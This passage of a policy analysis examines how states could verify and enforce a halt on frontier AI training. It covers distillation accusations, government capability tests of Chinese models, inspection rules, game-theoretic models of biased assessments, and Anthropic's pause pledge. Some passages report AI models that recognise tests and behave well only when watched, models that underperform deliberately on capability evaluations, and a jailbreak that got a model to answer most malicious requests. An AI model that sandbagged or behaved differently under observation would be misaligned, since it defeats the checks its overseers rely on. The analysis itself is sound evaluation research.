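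At least one of the lists can't be right as written. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave away for anyone to use. Such slips are a reason to ask for the records before acting on the accusation, though they don't refute it, and Anthropic's evidence partly supports it.

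China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as common practice, said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies from competition. The charge of a double standard has some basis, since Elon Musk has testified that his AI company distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, as Punto Informatico notes. But the ministry did not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where copying amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

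That account of the talks comes from Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which is also the best independent check so far. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba. Reuters found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. Government documents encouraged distillation in general but contained no instructions for companies to copy American models.

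The documents show that Chinese developers trained models on answers from American models, often openly. People still dispute how much this helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

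### The American government's tests of Chinese models

The United States has also published tests of what Chinese models can do, and these are closer to what an assessor would report. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the Chinese models performed worse and were less secure. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

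CAISI had a political assignment. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, it had to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and part of its role is to advance American leadership in AI. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An official can draw a self-serving conclusion from accurate tests, so the methods deserve separate attention.

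The next major DeepSeek evaluation was fairly careful. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months.

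Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. V4 scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, close to the best American model, GPT-5.5. It scored 44 percent on a private test of converting software between programming languages, while GPT-5.5 scored 78. The scores on hacking challenges were 32 and 71 percent, but CAISI had run V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest statistically. Hacking is also the field most likely to matter for a halt. Beijing can't check the result of a private test by rerunning it.

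If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, and an American model has reached the 32-hour threshold, V4 could complete tasks of about 23 hours by DeepSeek's estimate and 8 hours by CAISI's.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and K3 averaged 32.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. CAISI described the results as preliminary and said that the way K3 was hosted had further limited an already small set of tests. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards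 so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

Even if Moonshot did use Fable's answers, K3 was much worse at hacking than the leading American models, so nobody could conclude from the copying alone that it had crossed the threshold.

Other testers broadly agree that Chinese models are behind, though by less than eight months. The British institute, which has also run its own hacking tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, put the gap for open-weight models at four to seven months. thezvi guessed six months for K3. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that K3 solved none of the challenges in the company's hardest set, but was much more reliable than earlier open-weight models. Beijing might not accept the British institute as neutral, because Britain is an American ally. But the developers published these models'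 weights, so any country with enough chips can repeat most of the tests, which would make a false claim about them much easier to expose than one about a secret model.

None of these results suggests that the American government inflated Chinese abilities. It currently benefits when Chinese models score low, because that makes American companies look better and discourages customers from using Chinese products. If a halt applied only to the country whose model crossed the threshold, the government would benefit from high Chinese scores instead. CAISI's practice of choosing its benchmarks in advance would then matter more, because its staff could raise a Chinese model's score by giving the model more time and better tools.

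### Who decides whether to inspect?

An agreement needs a rule for deciding which allegations lead to an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection instead needs approval from 30 of the 51 council members.

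| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Effect of the vote | 31 votes stop an inspection | 30 votes allow one |
| Result if every member abstains | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Error the rule favours | Unnecessary inspections | Missed violations |

The chemical weapons and test ban rules differ most in effect when most states would rather not take sides, as in the Security Council's vote on Ukraine's laboratories. Of the Council's 15 members, two voted for Russia's proposed investigation and three voted against. Under the chemical weapons rule it would have gone ahead, because blocking it would have taken 12 votes, whereas a rule like the test ban's would have required nine votes in favour. Making inspections easy to start can protect the accused as well as the accuser. An investigation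 would probably have embarrassed Russia, provided that neutral inspectors carried it out and not the commission of Council members that Russia wanted.

Which rule is better depends on how much worse a missed crossing is than an unnecessary inspection. If it is ten times as bad, and an inspection would reliably reveal a crossing, inspecting makes sense whenever the chance of a crossing is above 9 percent. Even the careless accuser's allegation, at 14 percent, then justifies an inspection. If a missed crossing is only five times as bad, the chance has to be above 17 percent, and only the careful accuser's allegation justifies one.

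The test ban's stricter rule is workable because a worldwide network of sensors detects explosions, so council members would usually have some shared evidence to vote on. AI training has no comparable network. This is a reason to prefer the chemical weapons rule for AI, but AI inspections could expose more valuable secrets. The chemical treaty protects secrets through managed access, which lets the inspected state cover equipment and restrict what inspectors see as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the accusation. An AI agreement could combine the two approaches by letting inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects, but requiring a separate finding based on the tests before a halt begins.

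Neither rule would work in an agreement between the United States and China alone. With only two members, either each can force an inspection of the other or each can block one. The two countries could add neutral states to the council, or give each side a yearly quota of inspections that require no allegation. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Neither side had to accuse the other to request one, so requests weren't insulting and nobody was embarrassed when an inspection found nothing.

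### Penalties for abusive claims

Both treaties also allow penalties for abusive inspection requests. After an inspection, the chemical weapons council considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. The test ban's council could charge the state for preparations or suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the council. These penalties remain untested. In the chemical treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a short-notice inspection, even when several openly accused others of violations, so excessive caution has so far been a bigger problem than abuse.

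Having to repay the cost of an inspection would hardly deter a government that expected to delay a rival's multibillion-dollar programme. If the council recognized one in five abusive claims, a penalty would have to be more than five times the accuser's expected gain to deter it. Losing the right to request inspections would be a stronger deterrent, but the accuser's allies on the council might block that penalty.

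Heavy penalties would also deter honest accusations. Suppose the threat of punishment cuts the careless accuser's rate of false allegations from 30 percent to 2 percent, but also makes it report only 60 percent of real crossings. In the 1,000 situations, it makes 19 false allegations instead of 285, and 61 percent of its claims are now true. But it fails to report 20 of the 50 real crossings, up from 5. If a missed crossing could end in catastrophe, the harm from missing more of them may outweigh the benefit of fewer false allegations.

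It would be safer to punish deceit than error. A state that named the model and the facility and handed over what it knew should face no penalty if its claim turns out to be wrong. Even forged evidence doesn't prove that the accuser lied, because the accuser may have been fooled, as American officials seem to have been by the Niger documents. The council would need to show that the state knew the evidence was forged, which will rarely be possible.

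A government that makes false claims also loses credibility, which can hurt other countries when people disbelieve its later, true warnings. In early 2022 the United States correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but some people dismissed the warning because they remembered the false US claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

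## How much can be learned from assessments by interested parties?

A government that has never lied may still slant its assessments, because it wants something from their readers. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a decision maker can learn from a better-informed adviser who has a different goal. They weren't writing about AI, so this section's applications to State A and State B are original, as are most of the numbers.

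### An adviser who can say anything

The basic model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message about it. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, which means that sending it doesn't in itself leave the sender worse off, it commits nobody to anything, and the receiver can't check it.

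Suppose the danger of State A's model is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. State B knows θ. A council of other countries has to decide how strictly to restrict the model, also from 0 to 1, without knowing θ. The council wants the strictness to equal θ, but State B, as a rival, would prefer θ + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the one it wanted, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

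State B can't credibly report the exact danger. If the danger θ is 0.40, b is 0.05 and the council believes whatever it hears, State B will report 0.45. Once the council learns to subtract 0.05, State B will add more than that.

Vague messages can still be honest. If State B can say only "low", "medium" or "high", it can exaggerate only by a whole category, which may lead to stricter limits than even State B wants. When the truth lies on the boundary between two categories, State B must be equally happy with either message. In *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that each category must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N categories and the lowest has width x, their widths add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, which limits the number of categories.

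The standard example is b = 1/20. The left side of the inequality is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so State B can send three distinguishable messages. The boundaries between the categories are at 2/15 and 7/15, so the lowest category has width 2/15.

| State B's message | Actual danger | The council's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

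If the danger is just under 0.47, State B would like a strictness of about 0.52. Saying "medium" leads to a strictness of 0.30 and saying "high" leads to 0.73. Both are about equally far from what State B wants, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

The council learns less as the bias grows. The last column below gives the reduction in its average squared error compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Uncertainty removed |
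|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

State B can send two meaningfully different messages only if 4b < 1, so it can convey nothing once b reaches 1/4. Communication can fail in this way even though State B agrees with the council that more dangerous models need stricter limits.

A state that understates its own risk faces the same problem in reverse. If State A wants a strictness of θ − 1/20 for its own model, the boundaries move to 8/15 and 13/15, so "low" covers everything up to about 0.53 and "high" covers only the range above about 0.87. The council should therefore pay close attention when State A admits that its model is very dangerous, or when State B concedes that State A's model is safe. If the agreement called for a halt at 0.5, State A's "low" would include models on both sides of that threshold.

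These are the most informative outcomes possible, but they are not guaranteed. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that communication can fail completely even between parties with identical interests. If the council assumes that State B's reports are uninformative, State B has no reason to make them informative.

### When the only choice is whether to halt

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver can choose any level of strictness, but a halt is closer to a yes-or-no decision. Wolitzky notes that a sender who wants the same answer in every case can't convey any information through cheap talk. If State A would refuse a halt no matter how dangerous its model was, the council can ignore its reassurances.

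Most governments would want to stop at some level of danger. Suppose θ is now the chance that continuing causes a catastrophe, and the council would halt training if it thought this chance was above 20 percent. State A wants to halt only if the chance is above 30 percent. If it truthfully reports that the chance is below 30 percent, the council will estimate an average chance of 15 percent and let training continue. But if State A wants to halt only above 50 percent, a report of "below 50" implies an average of 25 percent, and the council will halt training whatever State A says.

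In this example, State A's assessment is useful only if State A tolerates less than twice as much risk as the council does. A more cautious council can therefore learn less from the same state.

When many levels of restriction are possible, the council may do better to let State A choose its own restrictions above a minimum. This mirrors the best rule of this kind that Wolitzky describes for a sender who wants higher values, which lets the sender pick any value up to a cap. With b = 1/20, the council's average squared error is then about a seventh of what it would be if it asked State A for an assessment and decided for itself. State A uses everything it knows when it chooses, and its choice is only 0.05 from the council's ideal in most cases, whereas a vague assessment would leave out much of what it knows.

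But the council has to promise not to overrule State A, and has to be confident that the bias is small. If the bias is 1/2 or more, the best rule gives State A no choice.

### Asking more than one state

The council could also ask several states. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. It finds that consulting both never helps when they are biased in the same direction, and always helps when they are biased in opposite directions. A longer debate in which opposed experts can rebut each other may even reveal the whole truth.

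For a halt, this suggests that the council should hear from State A's rival and not just from its ally. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a second careless accuser raised the chance of a crossing from 14 to 32 percent. Those accusers made their mistakes independently, so a second report added evidence, whereas Krishna and Morgan's experts both know the truth but may not tell it. An ally with its own intelligence sources can still help, but more by correcting errors than by correcting bias.

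Even the preference for opposed experts depends on the decision maker's role. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that when the decision maker delegates to the experts, a second expert can help even if it is as biased as the first, and equal biases are better than opposite ones. A council that lets states choose restrictions within limits might therefore want different advisers from a council that only listens to advice.

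The council could also ask State A and State B at the same time and punish both if they disagree, perhaps by halting both programmes. If each expects the other to tell the truth, neither gains by lying. Wolitzky doubts that such arrangements are robust, and they look especially fragile for AI. Two honest teams can get different results from the same model, so the council would often punish states that hadn't lied.

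A more promising approach is to ask each state about something in which it has no stake. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that several advisers, however biased, can usually reveal everything they know if the decision has more than one dimension.

Suppose the council has to set separate limits on hacking and biology. State A wants looser limits on hacking but agrees with the council about biology. State B wants stricter limits on biology but agrees with the council about hacking. The council can then ask State A about biology and State B about hacking, and neither gains by lying. More complicated versions of this method also work, unless the two states' biases point in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions.

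A leader that wants no halt and a follower that wants one have almost exactly opposite interests, so the council would have to find questions on which their interests differ in some other way. Wolitzky also describes later work by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi, in which full revelation can fail because some combinations of answers are impossible. He thinks partial revelation is more realistic, even with several senders.

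Unreliable communication can sometimes help too. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by Roger Myerson in which a sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon arrives only half the time. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is, but if it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the pigeon got lost or never left. This uncertainty can make the sender willing to use the pigeon when the sender wouldn't send a message that was certain to arrive.

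A confidential secretariat could play the same role by passing on only some of the warnings states send it. The benefit is tiny at b = 1/20. At b = 0.3, where a single direct message conveys nothing, the best such arrangement removes about 16 percent of the uncertainty. But a secretariat that deliberately discarded warnings about dangerous AI would be hard to defend in public.

### Evidence a state can hide but not forge

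An assessment is worth more if the state has to back it with evidence. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if a party can withhold evidence but can't forge it, withholding may not work for long.

Suppose State A can obtain a reliable certificate that rates its model's danger from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous and all levels equally likely, and wants the model to look safe. If it never showed certificates, others would assume an average of 3, so it would gain by showing a 1 or a 2. Once others know this, they take silence to mean 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so State A gains by showing a 3. Silence then means 4 or 5, so it shows a 4 as well. State A now withholds the certificate only at level 5, and others can infer that level from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

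But the certificate has to show that a model lacks an ability, which is much harder than showing that it has one. Sobel compares this to a pianist, who can prove that she is good by playing well but can't prove that she is no better than she sounds, because she might be playing badly on purpose. A developer can likewise prove that its model hacks well by letting it hack. A failed attempt proves little, since the developer may have chosen poor prompts or the model may have underperformed deliberately.

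Unravelling therefore works well when developers want to look capable, as they do when they advertise. Under a halt agreement they would want to look incapable, which they couldn't demonstrate as convincingly. An accuser is in a better position if it has access to the model. State B could download an open-weight model from State A and show the council what the model can do, but it would have no such access to a secret military model.

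Silence can also persist because the sender may have nothing to show, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose State A has reliable test results 75 percent of the time, and nobody else can tell whether it has them. Its model's danger is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. State A will publish results that show a danger below 2/3 and hide the rest.

In 100 such cases, State A has no results in 25 and hides bad results in another 25. The average danger is 1/2 in the first group and 5/6 in the second, so silence implies an average of 2/3. State A gains by publishing only if its results show less danger than that. Because half of the silent cases have no results to hide, silence suggests less danger than the hidden results show on average.

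If State A had results 96 percent of the time, it would publish everything up to 5/6, and it would be hiding bad results four-fifths of the times it stayed silent. An agreement could make silence more revealing by requiring tests on a fixed schedule and having the assessor confirm that each one took place, even before anyone sees the results. Without such a requirement, a developer may avoid testing altogether. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the adviser has to find out the state of the world for itself. An adviser has little reason to look for information that it would then want to withhold. A government may therefore prefer not to know whether its best model could help someone make a biological weapon.

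### A state that designs its own test

A state that has to publish every result can still influence a decision by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

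A government could do the reverse with safety tests. Suppose 400 of State A's 1,000 models have crossed the threshold, and the council lets a model's training continue only if the chance that it has crossed is 20 percent or less. Without a test, each model's chance is 40 percent, so the council stops training on all 1,000.

| State A's test | Safe models that continue | Models past the threshold that continue |
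|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 |
| A perfect test | 600 | 0 |
| The test State A would choose | 600 | 150 |

State A would choose a test that passes every safe model and 150 of the 400 that have crossed. A model that passes then has a 150 in 750 chance, or exactly 20 percent, of having crossed, so the council lets it continue. State A has published the test's true error rates and hidden no results.

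The council gains nothing from this test. At exactly 20 percent, it is indifferent between stopping a model and letting it continue, so it would do just as well by stopping all 1,000. A perfect test would have let the 600 safe models continue and stopped all the dangerous ones. The council should therefore judge a test mainly by how many crossings it misses, and shouldn't be reassured just because a state describes the test's errors honestly.

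Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that the sender chooses a test in advance and sticks to it, which Wolitzky notes is often inappropriate. If State A can drop a test after seeing a bad result, the published error rates no longer apply to the results it reports. Advance commitment solves that problem, but if State A also designs the test, the council can be bound to one that is useless to the council.

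### Tests that a developer can falsify

A developer can also interfere with a test that somebody else designed. In *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022), Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta model a tester who wants to approve only those who meet a certain standard. The person under test can secretly falsify what the test measures, at a cost. The best test has a pass mark stricter than the real standard, so some people who meet the standard have to falsify to pass. The tester also approves some of those who fall short, which gives them less reason to cheat.

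A developer trying to avoid a halt would falsify its results by making its model look weaker. Suppose continuing to train is worth $1 billion to the developer, and each hour by which it understates the length of task its model can complete costs it $200 million in expected penalties and wasted work. The developer will then understate the length by up to five hours. If the assessor approves every model that scores below 32 hours, it will also approve models that can actually complete 37-hour tasks.

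The assessor could approve only scores below 27 hours. A developer whose model can do 32-hour tasks could then just manage to understate its ability enough to pass, and a developer with a stronger model couldn't. But a developer with a 30-hour model, which is within the agreed limit and should be approved, would have to understate its ability by three hours or stop training.

If the assessor also approved 40 percent of the models that scored above the pass mark, cheating would be worth only $600 million. Developers would hide at most three hours, and the pass mark could rise to 29. But approving a very dangerous model 40 percent of the time would defeat the purpose of a halt, though this approach may be sensible for a product with a minor defect. Making falsification more expensive, for instance through surprise tests and larger penalties, would be better. If each hidden hour cost $400 million,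 the developer would hide at most two and a half hours.

The problem is bigger if a developer can hide half of a model's ability, as in the earlier example of weak elicitation. The assessor would have to set the pass mark at 16 hours to catch every model that can complete 32-hour tasks. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, an honest developer would then have to stop four months early.

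Ordinary reports can also be burdensome but not impossible to falsify, a case Navin Kartik examines in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Blume and colleagues describe related work in which every sender exaggerates but the receiver can still work out the truth, provided that the scale has no upper limit. But a scale of AI risk ends at "no danger". States that understate their risk couldn't report anything lower, so the council couldn't tell which of the models they called harmless really were.

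### Research on AI

Researchers have begun to apply game theory to AI evaluation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes research on strategic behaviour in AI evaluation as "still nascent". The paper focuses on AI systems that might deceive their testers, and doesn't model a developer or government that might do so.

In one of their examples, a company starts with a 50 percent chance that its coding assistant is misaligned and tests it 1,000 times. If a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random in 1 percent of tasks, a perfect record reduces the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that can recognize a test will behave well all 1,000 times, so the company will learn nothing. An assessor would likewise learn nothing from watching a developer that always knew which sessions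 were being watched.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) combines cheap talk with evidence that the receiver can check at a cost. Five language models played both sender and receiver in tournaments based on job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. Models that were good at persuading were often worse at judging what they were told. Senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on what the receiver could verify. An AI assessor with a limited budget should expect states to behave similarly, because checking one kind of claim gives them more reason to mislead it about the others.

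Neither paper is about governments assessing each other's models under a treaty. The applications to State A and State B therefore rest on analogy, and no experiment has tested them.

### Where the models fit AI poorly

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the council knows exactly how biased State B is. Real governments may not even know which way another state is biased, because State A's preferred timing under a freeze depends on how it expects its lead to change. Unless they know that private forecast, they can't tell whether to adjust State A's report up or down.

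Some messages remain believable even when the receiver isn't sure whether the sender is biased. Blume and colleagues describe a model of this situation by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, in which an unbiased sender can still reveal some low values exactly. For a state that might be understating its danger, the equivalent would be an exact report of high danger.

Publishing the states' interests would be of limited help to the council. In a laboratory experiment, Chung and Harbaugh found that making experts' incentives public can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice. Most of their subjects were also somewhat reluctant to lie, which the basic cheap-talk model leaves out. It is less clear whether governments are similarly reluctant, since the officials who write a report may not be the ones who decide what it should say.

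Crawford and Sobel also assume that the sender knows the truth and that both sides start with the same beliefs. But nobody knows how dangerous a frontier model is, and governments start with very different views. As with the careless accuser's allegation, they can still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence, so honest assessments may look biased. States should therefore share test records as well as conclusions, so that the council can separate the evidence from each government's initial beliefs.

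Repeated dealings can make states more honest, because a state caught in a lie loses influence over later decisions. But Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) shows how an enemy can tell the truth about small matters to earn trust, then lie when the stakes are high enough. If being believed is worth $1 billion to State A at each yearly review, and it expects ten more reviews, it will lie once a lie is worth more than $10 billion. Avoiding a halt could easily be worth that much. Years of accurate routine reports are therefore only weak evidence that State A will tell the truth about a model whose training might be halted.

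Concern for reputation can also distort honest advice. An American expert who believes that a Chinese model has crossed the threshold might soften the report to avoid looking prejudiced. But Blume and colleagues describe a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which advisers who care enough about appearing honest reveal everything they know. Which effect is stronger depends on whether people judge the expert by the report's accuracy or by whom it hurts.

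A government's assessment is also harder to interpret because the domestic groups that influence it can have different biases. The military may want to keep a model secret, its developers may want to advertise it, and the safety institute may want to warn people. The official assessment may be a compromise between them.

A government or developer also speaks to several audiences at once. Wolitzky notes that a public statement can be more believable than a private one if the sender wants to mislead two audiences in opposite directions. A developer that wants investors to think its model is powerful and an assessor to think it is weak can't mislead both with one public score. But speaking in public can make honesty harder. State A might be frank with a trusted ally in private but say nothing useful if a rival is listening. An agreement may therefore need public test scores for developers and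 a confidential channel for governments.

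## Can pre-agreed tests and automatic consequences prevent manipulation?

Governments have reasons to slant what they say about each other's models, so an agreement could leave them less to decide. Under this approach, called pre-commitment, the parties would agree on the tests, the threshold and the consequences before anyone knew whom they would hurt. A result above the threshold would then start a halt without a vote.

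### A protocol from test to halt

The protocol below is an original design that is not part of any treaty, and its numbers are invented. It assumes an assessor that neither side controls and a council of nine member states.

1. Sealed tests. The assessor writes several hundred tasks in secret and publishes a digital fingerprint of each. Once it has the model, it draws 100 of them at random. It opens the used tasks after the finding, so that both sides can read them and confirm from the fingerprints that nobody swapped them.
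2. Fixed elicitation. Every model gets at least the same 30 days, computing budget, tools and further training. The assessor tests it with common software and with the developer's own, and counts the higher score.
3. Pass mark. Each task takes a skilled person about 32 hours. A model crosses the threshold if it completes at least 50 of the 100.
4. Retest. The developer or the assessor can ask for one retest on 100 fresh tasks, which takes another 30 days. The developer stops training the model in the meantime. The model has crossed if it completes at least 100 of all 200 tasks.
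5. Deadline. The assessor reports by day 60. If it doesn't, its latest score becomes the finding.
6. Refused access. If a developer or government keeps the assessor out, the model counts as having crossed. An emergency can postpone the test by two weeks, but only if training stops.
7. Automatic halt. The halt begins a week after the finding unless six of the nine council members vote to stop it.

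This takes up to 67 days. If task length doubles every four months, the rate used earlier, it would grow by 46 percent in 67 days of uninterrupted training, but by only 19 percent if a retest pauses training after 30 days.

The pass mark is reliable only for models far from the threshold. A model whose true success rate on such tasks is 40 percent has about a 3 percent chance of reaching 50 out of 100 by luck, and one whose true rate is 60 percent has about a 2 percent chance of falling short. Adding a second set of 100 tasks brings both error rates below 0.3 percent. But a model whose true rate is exactly 50 percent reaches the pass mark about half the time, however many tasks the assessor adds. The tests also require a lot of labor. One person would need 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, to attempt 100 of these tasks once to check how long they take.

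The seventh step uses reverse voting, under which a decision stands unless a specified majority votes against it, as with inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. If a halt needed six votes in favour, four abstentions would block it. Under reverse voting, those abstentions help keep the halt in place, so governments that abstain to avoid offending anyone effectively support it, even if it rests on a flawed test.

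### Why a state might bind itself early

It is easy to promise to halt AI training before a halt would cause any losses, but the temptation to break the promise is strongest when the halt is due. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated this problem with the example of a flood plain. A government may say it won't build dams to protect houses there, but people build the houses anyway because they expect it to give in once the houses exist. Likewise, a developer will start a training run if it expects its government to let the run continue once the developer has spent billions on it.

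Suppose a halt costs the state whose model crosses the threshold $10 billion, and the reduction in danger is worth $8 billion to each of two states. Once the test result is known, the state that crossed would lose $2 billion by halting, so it refuses. Before the test, if each state is equally likely to cross first, each expects to gain $3 billion from an agreement to halt, because 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3.

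The agreement is unattractive to a state that thinks it has more than an 80 percent chance of crossing first. A leader with a six-month advantage might put its chance at 95 percent and expect to lose $1.5 billion from the agreement. The follower would expect to gain $7.5 billion, so it could afford to compensate the leader, but both would now negotiate with a good idea of who will pay. Pre-commitment therefore helps most when the race is close or when the parties commit several model generations ahead.

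Tests fixed that early, however, may be out of date when they apply. Anthropic's experience with its own rules shows this, and also how easily a company can release itself from its commitments.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels in advance, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and the company committed to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

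Anthropic soon dropped or loosened the fixed parts of its policy. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified beforehand, saying that such tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer and a rule to spend 1 percent of computing on elicitation, because methods like these went out of date. And it decided that one of its triggers, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help, didn't justify stricter safeguards at the level first chosen. If a model reached that level, the company would now test it further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards.

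In May 2025 Anthropic put its third level of safeguards into effect for the first time. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Its reason was that the main danger came from many people getting round a model's safeguards, much more than from an employee stealing the model. These changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic was revising its own obligations while it knew more than anyone else about how close its models were to triggering them.

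In February 2026 it removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial left the matter unclear, and by the time such trials ended more powerful models were available.
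- Politics. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the company's thresholds had not produced the wider agreement on risk that it had hoped for.
- Cost. One company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest of them as not currently possible.

The policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. An executive similarly told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

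Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, but it has not yet matched them. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation exists.

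Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic's old pledge was ever very firm. Since 2024 a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They also report that Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold. Such a declaration would have been too damaging to the company. The same incentive could arise under any rule that triggers a halt. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

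Anthropic made the change before reaching the higher levels, so nobody learned whether it would have paused. The policy did work when compliance was manageable, since the company adopted its third level of safeguards while still unsure whether its models needed them. The argument about competitors would be much weaker under an agreement that bound them all. The tests would still be ambiguous, and an international assessor would have to interpret them while two governments argued over the answer.

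### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The alternative to a fixed rule is to let officials stop a model when they judge it necessary. The US government did this in June 2026, when it stopped people from using two models. It did not stop any training, so this was not a training halt, but it is the clearest recent case of a government shutting off frontier AI on its own judgement.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems, and Fable 5, with stronger ones, went to the public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties"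 for failing to comply, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

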